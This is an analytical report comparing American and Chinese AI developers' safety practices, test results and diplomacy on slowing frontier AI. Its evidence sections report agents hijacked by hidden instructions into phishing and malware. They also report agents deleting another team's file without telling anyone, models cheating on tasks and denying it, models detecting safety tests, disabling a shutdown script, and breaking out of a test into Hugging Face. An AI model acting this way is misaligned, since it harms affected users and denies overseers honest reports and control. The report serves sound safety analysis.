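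Japan and South Korea opened safety institutes in 2024, but neither country publishes much safety research for its size. The Gulf states do even less, and none of them is in ETO's top ten for safety articles or was a founding member of the international network of safety institutes. The region's main centre is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, where researchers helped build Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that tests whether models refuse dangerous requests.

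The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) found that developed countries were generally better prepared for AI risks, but that planning for threats to human survival was lacking everywhere. Countries that fund and publish more research may therefore still be unprepared for the worst outcomes.

### London, Abu Dhabi and Beijing

Safety would suffer least if American research moved to London. A lab there could hire experienced alignment researchers and work with the UK's AI Security Institute. The same research might be about as dangerous there as in San Francisco, in which case moving it wouldn't raise the total danger. Toronto and Montreal would be similar, although Canada's AI safety institute has less money and experience.

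Abu Dhabi has far less safety research than Beijing, but American companies moving training there could still be less dangerous than China taking the lead in AI, because they could keep their alignment staff in California. The danger would come mostly from a company that went to the Gulf to escape American safety rules and left its safety team behind. It would find few local researchers to replace that team and no experienced government institute to check its work.

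If Chinese labs took the lead, they would do so with their own staff, though they could also draw on a large and fast-growing group of university researchers and read most American alignment research for free. But a published method makes a model safer only when someone at the company has the time and authority to use it. If Chinese developers really have only five to ten people each for that work, they could be much less careful than China's output of papers suggests.

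## How do Chinese and American developers compare in practice?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do more to make their models safe than any Chinese developer whose practices are public, but the same isn't true of American companies in general. In the best-known rating, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gets a lower grade than two of the three Chinese companies included. In the newest independent tests, American models had both the lowest and the highest rates of cheating.

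### Grades for safety practices

The rating comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collects model documentation, research papers, test results and companies' answers to a survey. Seven experts, including Yi Zeng, who works in Beijing, then grade each company in each area and decide for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averages their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A).

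| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F |
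| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

By June 2026, all five American companies had published a safety framework, a document in which a company says which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. None of the three Chinese companies had. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts. They described leaving the safety of highly advanced AI entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

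This method favours companies that publish more about their work. A company that tested its models carefully but published nothing would look much like one that didn't test them. Zhipu and Alibaba got their best grades in the current harms category, which depends more on how models behave, and beat both Meta and xAI there. Some of the gap between the countries is therefore probably due to differences in disclosure.

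The same bias can make American companies look better than they should, because they get credit for promises they may not keep. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have put a durable one in place. But outsiders could notice the retreat only because these companies had published their pledges, whereas DeepSeek had no published framework.

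The index leaves out Moonshot and ByteDance. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before several Chinese companies changed their practices.

### What changed in China in 2026

In October, ByteDance's research unit, Seed, created an Alignment & Preparedness team and advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) cites a state-backed newspaper's report that Seed was the first leading Chinese lab to set up a separate safety department. Ten people would be a small team at Anthropic, but CMLKevin and Sun estimated that the main Chinese developers had five to ten each. Seed also promised the team as much compute as its frontier-model teams can get, and said it would seek independent testing. Those promises,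 if kept, will matter more than the number of hires.

DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the job. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing it in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The institute had given DeepSeek an F for existential safety a few months earlier, so its grades may already understate what the company does.

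Zhipu and Moonshot dealt with hacking, which was a more immediate worry:

- On 14 August Zhipu announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
- On 24 October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, having removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and from the simulated tasks it practised on. On Moonshot's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported.

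Zhipu's delay in releasing GLM-5.3 was a much weaker safeguard than the American equivalent. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of hacking, and that this requirement has no end date. Zhipu let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks, then released the weights to everyone. Two weeks could still help defenders find and fix some flaws before attackers had the same tool.

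Moonshot's changes lasted beyond the release but had a modest effect. The filtered model failed 19% of the hacking tasks instead of 9.5%, but it still did better than Moonshot's previous model. Moonshot gave up some progress in hacking ability, which a company with no interest in safety would not have done.

### Compliance, chips and outside checks

The Asia Society, an American nonprofit, published *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of observations from people who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. They found that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities, although some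 safety institutes were paying more attention to it.

Several people at the conference blamed US chip restrictions, arguing that they leave Chinese labs with less compute for testing and that a lab short of resources is more likely to cut corners. They said that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more chips.

That reply explains only a small part of the difference. Testing for dangerous abilities costs far less than training, about a thousandth as much in Scott Alexander's estimate for a large American model. Publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower protection policy requires no chips. Staff time seems to be a bigger obstacle. According to CMLKevin and Sun, employees of Chinese labs say that slowing down the development cycle is widely seen as too costly. Chip shortages could matter more for alignment research that involves repeatedly training large models,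 and they do make each month more valuable to a lab that is trying to catch up. But labs with more chips would probably use most of them for capabilities, as American labs have.

Paul Triolo attended the same conference and took a more favourable view, mainly because he looked at institutes rather than companies. He thinks China has stopped debating whether it needs dedicated safety institutions and is now deciding how to divide the work. Shanghai AI Lab runs OpenCompass, a system with hundreds of tests. It knows how frontier models work because it trains its own, but this also makes it a competitor of the companies it might have to judge. Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can demand to see a company's model before release.

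American companies have given outsiders more access. Anthropic let METR work inside the company for weeks and then publicly criticise the company's risk assessment. No Chinese company seems to have given an independent evaluator that kind of access.

Official Chinese tests are changing to cover more frontier risks. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, observed that Chinese tests concentrated on compliance with domestic laws and values, while foreign tests gave more attention to frontier risks. Three months later, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its own benchmark, according to Concordia AI. This matters a lot if companies mostly do what the tests require, because they would then have a reason to measure these risks.

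Incident reports are harder to compare. OpenAI has described its models' break-ins in some detail, while the Future of Life Institute gave the three Chinese companies a D or a D- for sharing information. If a similar accident happened at one of them, the public might not hear about it. The long list of American incidents reflects real failures, but also a greater willingness to report them.

### Safeguards against misuse

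A model can help people do harm, or it can do harm that nobody asked for. Misuse safeguards, such as refusing to help build a weapon, address the first danger, while alignment concerns the second. A model could refuse every criminal's request and still deceive its developers, so refusal tests are weak evidence of whether a lab would keep control of a much more capable system.

The best-known comparison of Chinese and American models is mostly about misuse and security. In September 2025 the US government's CAISI tested DeepSeek's models against American ones. The testers hid malicious instructions in material that an agent would read while working for a user. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on the American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails,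 ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Such large differences are unlikely to be accidents of the test. But R1-0528 came out more than a year ago, in May 2025, and DeepSeek has released several models since, so the figure of 12 isn't a reliable description of Chinese AI today.

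Chinese testers found similar weaknesses soon afterwards. CAICT examined 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk, according to Concordia AI. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of their attempts, and the models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced tricks. CAICT had no obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad. But it tested no American models alongside them, so its results don't show whether the Chinese models' safeguards were weaker than American ones.

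Newer tests make nationality look less important. In November 2026 the security company Gray Swan held a public competition in which thousands of people attacked 24 anonymous models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3% of attempts, and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. Nemotron is an open-weight model from Nvidia, which is also an American company.

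### Evidence on alignment

Gray Swan measures cheating separately from misuse. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks that they can appear to finish by taking a shortcut. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

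| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the seven models least prone to fraud all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models from Zhipu, Moonshot and Nvidia were among the worst, though Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were worse still. The Chinese models, from Zhipu and Moonshot, therefore did much worse than the best American ones but better than two publicly available American models.

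Cheating on a storage task is far less serious than escaping human control, but it matters because it may lead to worse behavior. An Anthropic study in August found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Models can learn to cheat because of ordinary flaws in their training tasks. CMLKevin and Sun examined tasks that the Chinese company Xiaomi had published for training its MiMo v2.6 model and reported that two-thirds leaked information through the record of past changes to the code. A model that finds the answer there gets the same reward as one that solves the problem, so it learns to look for leaks.

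American labs have the same problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of AI catastrophe, cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming test. Its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. The two tests are too different to show how much Anthropic improved, but the gap between the results shows that a single percentage can badly misrepresent a company. In July the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that another British evaluation found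 agents running on the two companies' models taking unauthorised actions online.

The training method can also matter more than the developer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated most often, in 13.9% of cases. However, R1-Zero was a research experiment that DeepSeek trained by trial and error alone, without first showing it worked examples, so its result doesn't fairly represent the models DeepSeek sells.

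Chinese researchers have also published unflattering results. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), Shanghai AI Lab tested remedies for several dangers and had much more success with manipulation than with deception. With one remedy, a measure of how far models shifted people's opinions fell by up to 62%. Removing flawed examples from the training data made models only slightly more honest, and reward hacking persisted in agents that change as they gain experience.

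Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform provides similar evidence. Its report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. An August update found that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These indices reflect both a model's capabilities and how safely it behaves, so they can rise sharply even if no developer has become more careless.

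All these tests become less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. In June, Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often did, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level within months. Older comparisons may therefore have been unfair to Chinese models. If American models recognised tests more often and behaved well because of it, they would have looked safer than they were.

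### Why open weights matter

Most leading Chinese models have open weights, which limits what safeguards can achieve. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious accounts, and fix or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can run it without any filter or train it a little further so that it stops refusing, and the developer can't recall the copies. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* covers both problems.

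Moonshot's approach of leaving hacking material out of the training data suits open weights better than refusals do. Someone who strips out a model's refusals regains access to everything the model knows, but can't recover material it was never trained on. A skilled attacker could train the model on hacking data, but that takes more work. A two-week delay can't replace permanent limits on access, because the weights are just as easy to modify after the delay ends.

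If an American slowdown sent customers to Chinese models, more of the world's AI use would go unsupervised, even if Chinese developers were as careful as American ones. This would mostly increase misuse. The effect on loss of control is less clear. The open models are several months behind the frontier, but if a dangerous one did appear, it would run on thousands of computers that no single company could switch off.

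There are good arguments for openness as well:

- **Defence.** Moonshot says open models help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a closed American model refused requests to help with the defence, and defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 instead, as Graylin and colleagues recount.
- **Research.** Outsiders need a model's weights to study what happens inside it, and they can repeat each other's experiments. Alignment researchers who don't work at a frontier lab depend heavily on open models.
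- **Power.** If only a few companies control the best models, they can raise prices, cut off customers or give in to a government. People who hold a copy of the weights are safe from that.

These benefits are largest for models that are useful but not very dangerous. Open release becomes harder to justify as models get better at hacking or helping to make weapons, because attackers need to succeed only once and defenders can be slow to install fixes. American companies release open models too, and Nvidia's also did badly in Gray Swan's tests, so a rule that covered only China would miss part of the risk.

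### Does the company or the country matter more?

The Future of Life Institute's scores allow a rough comparison, with the five American companies averaging 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74. Nationality accounts for about 43% of the variation among the eight scores. The rest is variation within each country, almost all of it among the American companies, since the Chinese scores are bunched near the bottom. These percentages are very approximate because they are based on only eight companies. Chinese developers can be expected to have published few safety measures, while American developers are much harder to predict.

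Even models from the same company can behave very differently. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon. The Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line, and a company may put less work into making such models behave well.

The effect of a slowdown depends on which developers lose ground and which gain it. By the institute's grades, moving work from xAI to Alibaba would make little difference, while moving it from Anthropic to DeepSeek would be a large step down. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the best grades and do most American frontier research, so a slowdown of the whole industry would mainly restrain careful developers. A rule that required good safety practices before a company could train its next model would restrict careless developers the most.

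This supports the premise that the Chinese developers likely to gain ground do less alignment work than the American ones likely to lose it. In the earlier arithmetic, *k* (how dangerous a unit of work is abroad compared with at home) is therefore probably greater than 1, but the tests don't measure how much greater. An agent that is 12 times as easy to hijack doesn't make its developer's research 12 times as dangerous, because the danger also depends on how capable the model is and what its users let it control. OpenAI's newest models cheat less than any other developer's, but earlier that year OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into another company.

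## Would China slow down too?

China has not agreed to slow down frontier AI, and it probably wouldn't copy an American slowdown within the first year. But Chinese officials have paid more attention to loss of control in 2026, and the two governments now have a formal dialogue in which they could discuss it. Even a partial Chinese slowdown would help. In the earlier formula, it has the same effect as Chinese dependence on American progress, so if Chinese labs slowed by half as much as American labs, a seven-month American lead would just last through a one-year American halt.

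### Is China racing for the same goal?

Many specialists think the Chinese government and American labs want different things from AI. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Kyle Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He means that its leaders take AI very seriously but mainly want it used in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, much as they once wanted computers and the internet used there.

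Official Chinese policy mostly emphasizes applying AI over reaching AGI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should become self-reliant in AI and direct it strongly towards applications. The AI+ plan of that August set targets for how widely people and businesses use AI devices and agents (70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030), but none for reaching AGI.

The heads of Chinese labs sound much more like their American counterparts. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI and that it would leave applications to others. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was now a certainty and only a first step towards superintelligence. Alibaba is backing this goal with a $53 billion three-year plan, and the Financial Times reported that ByteDance intended to spend about $23 billion in 2026. Both sums also pay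 for ordinary cloud services, though, and are small compared with what the largest American companies are spending.

The Chinese state also seems interested in AGI. The Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in April 2023, and the city of Beijing published measures to promote it a month later. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so these statements are weaker evidence of that interest than some translations suggest. David Edelman, who appeared with Chan, thinks the idea of a race is more deeply embedded in Chinese policy than in American policy, where he sees it more as a justification after the fact.

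Several Chinese companies are probably trying to build AGI under a government that has other priorities. Such a government would give up less by limiting the largest training runs than one pursuing AGI would, since factories can use models well short of the frontier. It would be much less willing to limit chips or electricity, which every AI application needs.

### What Beijing means by AI safety

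Chinese policy puts all of AI safety under the broad label *anquan*, and the oldest part of it is content control. Rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". To help companies comply, a standards body called TC260 listed 31 risks for them to test for. The first group includes subversion and harm to the national image, and nothing on the list covers loss of control over AI.

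TC260 has since gone a lot further. In September, it published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main AI regulator. The preface describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement. TC260 asks for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of AI will exceed what people can foresee and control. One of the framework's five principles is preventing loss of control.

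TC260's framework lists specific risks, including models that take permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. It also describes models that disabled a shutdown script and others that broke out of a test into real outside systems to improve their scores. The last example probably refers to OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face.

In the same document, TC260 also raises the older concern that bad training data can harm a model's "value alignment" and lead it to produce illegal information, so alignment here partly means obeying Chinese censorship. It also calls innovation the "first priority".

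Other official bodies have moved in the same direction, though unevenly. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* shows that CAICT, the state think tank that ranked loss of control as only a medium-to-low priority in 2025, had narrowed its testing before then. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, checked models for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", but an update a year later reported only on hallucination (invented facts). CAICT restored loss of control to its tests in early 2026. In September, Concordia AI reported that the regulator itself had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

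CAICT's ranking is a year old and predates the Hugging Face break-in. It may no longer reflect official thinking, but no newer ranking seems to have replaced it.

### Which rules bind companies?

The new language about loss of control is not binding. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the previous version of the framework as a non-binding document that might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs observed that the CAC had not hurried to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and was using TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence. Lawmakers have also added AI to existing legislation instead of passing a separate AI law, and Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, found that this revision created no new obligations for developers.

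China's binding rules for AI companies mostly cover services offered to the public. Before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The 2023 rules exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a lab that trained a dangerous model and used it only for its own research.

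For a slowdown, the most important gap in Chinese law is that the regulator's powers don't yet cover training. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside a lab, before any release. The regulator has plenty of practice at stopping launches and could probably extend its powers to training quickly if the leadership wanted that, but it would have almost no existing work on technical limits to build on.

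### Beijing's answer to pacing

Amodei's September essay called for slowing frontier development and for keeping advanced chips from China. Beijing responded mainly to the second proposal. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry treated the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony". The phrase "Cold War" appears in the headline but not in the ministry's quoted words.

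The state-owned Global Times also quoted criticism from three researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, said that Amodei accepted that Chinese cooperation would eventually be needed but was trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, argued that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure".

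Xiang is right that the two requests conflict. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should slow down under a plan intended to keep it behind. TC260's framework lists export controls by "certain countries" as a risk to the AI supply chain, so what Washington considers a safety measure is a safety problem in official Chinese usage. But these objections concern American motives and don't settle whether slower development would make the world safer.

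Three researchers chosen by a state newspaper are also a poor sample of Chinese expert opinion. In March 2024 several leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. The behavior it opposes is fairly close to what Amodei wants to limit. The statement included no demand for chip controls, which probably made it much easier to sign.

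### What the two governments have agreed

The talks have moved quickly by diplomatic standards but have produced very little in writing. The only earlier talks were held in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) called this the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries as of June, and noted that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of president.

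Trump and Xi restarted the diplomatic process on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced the new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the US had issued no parallel statement as of June. The first round took place in September as part of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi's visit to Washington later that month produced the first matching statements from the two governments, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with another round of talks in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after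 an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

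| Meeting in 2026 | In both governments' written statements | From one side, or only spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing on the dialogue by June | China announces an AI dialogue |
| Washington, September | Dialogue on risks and benefits; channel for AI incidents | Trump says the US won't be "putting on brakes" |
| Shenzhen, November | No new AI commitment | Bessent describes an understanding on military AI |

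Nothing in the table commits either country to slow down. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release. Sharing them would help, since two countries can't agree to hold back a dangerous model unless they agree on how to recognise one.

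The Asia Society's analysis explains why even willing leaders might not get much further. In both countries, few of the people who know how to test frontier models have authority, and the agencies in charge lack that expertise. CAISI, the main American testing body, can't block a release, and China has no clearly empowered equivalent. The analysis predicts at least one to two years of work on piecemeal technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, starting with cybersecurity and biological misuse. Its most optimistic scenario includes recursive self-improvement.

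Americans disagree about whether talks with China should cover the pace of frontier AI development. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress called for the September talks to address pacing directly. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith and recommends narrow talks combined with maximum pressure through export controls. China's foreign ministry says it is willing to keep talking but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

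### What would a joint slowdown limit?

Inspectors cannot check a promise to "slow down," so negotiators would have to choose something that can be counted. Each option has a different weakness.

| Limit on | How inspectors could count it | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Manufacturers' sales records, serial numbers, visits to data centres | Smuggled chips and undeclared factories |
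| Data-centre power | Satellite images, grid connections, meters | Many small sites |
| Training runs | Records from the chips, compared with the developer's logs | Better algorithms, which get more out of the same run |

The size of the limit largely determines how hard it is to enforce. The largest training runs had passed 10^26 operations by early 2025. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so finishing a 10^26-operation run in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts, at a site that would be hard to hide. A run of 10^24 operations would need only about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt to finish in the same time, and would fit in an ordinary office building.

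The strictest detailed proposal, a draft agreement published in November 2025 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the lower figure. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor every cluster with more than 16 H100s' worth of computing power. The agreement would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, because otherwise the same limit would permit stronger models every year. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a fixed limit would allow the equivalent of eight times as much training after two years.

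Milder proposals would limit the pace of AI development. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the largest AI projects, and an agreement to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. This resembles Amodei's pacing and would be easier for the US and Chinese governments to accept than a ban. But inspectors would have to measure capability, which is harder than counting chips, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

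An agreement also needs a response to cheating. The simplest is for the other side to go back to full speed, but that works only if it discovers the cheating in time. If the United States began with a seven-month lead and wanted to keep at least three, it would have to detect and answer a secret Chinese programme running at full speed within four months. MIRI's draft goes further and would let members take drastic action against a violator, including sabotage. That threat might deter cheating, but a mistaken accusation could also lead to war.

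China has as much reason as the United States to worry about cheating. American labs have seven times as much compute as China's, so they could pull away very quickly if they broke an agreement. Beijing would therefore want its own inspectors at American data centres, which American companies and intelligence agencies would hate.

### Could inspectors catch a cheat?

The case that they could begins with the supply chain. A handful of companies make nearly all the world's advanced AI chips and the memory inside them, so inspectors could start counting at the factory. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out in 2023 how they might check what the chips are doing:

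1. Each chip occasionally saves a compact record of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a full log of every large training run, including the data and settings.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their records.
4. They rerun short stretches of the log on a trusted computer and check that the results match.

A large hidden training run would leave records that don't match any log. Inspectors would need to sample only a small share of the chips, because such a run uses thousands of them for weeks. The model could stay in the developer's building, because the trusted computer could be there too.

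In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify compliance with an agreement, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once. But they found that much of the technology did not exist yet or had never faced a serious attack.

Doubters can point to the chips that already escape American controls. By Epoch's middle estimate, China had enough smuggled chips by the end of 2025 for about 20 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations. Chinese factories are a growing second source. If the United States can't track chips that its own companies design, an international agency would struggle to count China's. An agreement could give China a reason to declare its chips, but inspectors would still have to find any it left out.

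Research on arms control raises a deeper objection. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control agreements are rare because inspections intrusive enough to catch cheating often reveal secrets that would help an enemy attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later added that agreements are hardest when civilian and military uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy. AI meets both conditions. It is used across many industries, and a data centre that serves customers can train a dangerous model later the same day.

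Past arms treaties support both sides. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors confirmed the destruction of more than 2,600 missiles, although the treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people.

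Verification therefore looks feasible for very large training runs at known sites, if both governments want it and spend a year or more preparing. It looks much weaker for small runs, algorithmic research and undeclared chips. An agreement limited to the largest runs could still delay the most capable models, but the governments would need to tighten it regularly as algorithms improved.

### Would an American slowdown encourage China?

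An American slowdown could make warnings about AI more believable in China. Chinese critics suspect that talk of safety is a cover for containing China, but that accusation is harder to make against a company that gives up months of progress than against one that only publishes essays about the risks. Lifland's plan for an American pause followed by negotiations relies on this effect.

Chinese companies have already become more cautious in ways that resemble American practice. Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 a week after OpenAI began pausing work over cyber risks, and ByteDance created its alignment team in October. Both companies had their own reasons, so the timing does little to prove that they were following American companies. But their actions suggest that Chinese companies will take some precautions without a treaty when they see a concrete danger.

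The closest precedent for a whole country is less encouraging in the short run. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in September 1992. China kept testing for almost four years, until July 1996, and signed the test ban treaty that September. American restraint probably helped make a treaty possible, but China joined only after finishing the tests it wanted, which helped modernise its warheads. In AI, a four-year delay would be far longer than the American lead.

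China also has a reason to wait, because a freeze today would keep it in second place. Beijing would prefer to catch up before agreeing to one. If the United States halted unconditionally, China could catch up without accepting any limits itself. Washington would get more from a conditional offer. For example, it could promise to wait 90 days before using a new model for AI research, as long as China's leading labs do the same and let outsiders check.

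Export controls complicate any such offer. They make it safer for the United States to slow down first by protecting its lead, but they also give Beijing its best argument that the slowdown is a trap. McGuire would keep up the pressure until China reconsiders. That might work, since a country short of chips gains less from an unrestricted race. So far, though, the controls have mostly encouraged China to build its own chips, which would be harder for outsiders to count. Washington could instead offer limited sales of chips that report their location and use, in return for inspections. This would give up a little of the American lead but make an agreement easier to verify.

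A short American slowdown would probably have little effect on China's pace. A longer one with clear conditions would make Chinese restraint somewhat more likely, especially on hacking, biological weapons and AI that improves itself, which Chinese officials have also named as dangers. A long halt without conditions would probably make restraint less likely until China had caught up, because Beijing would already have the concession it might have traded for.

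## Does slowing down alone make catastrophe more or less likely?

At first, the United States would probably be slowing down alone. The chance of a catastrophe would fall if the benefit of the extra care outweighed the added risk of a less careful developer developing advanced AI first. Nobody can test this in advance, but economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such races. These models can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because researchers choose most of the input values, but they show when caution is likely to backfire.

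### A race in which safety costs speed

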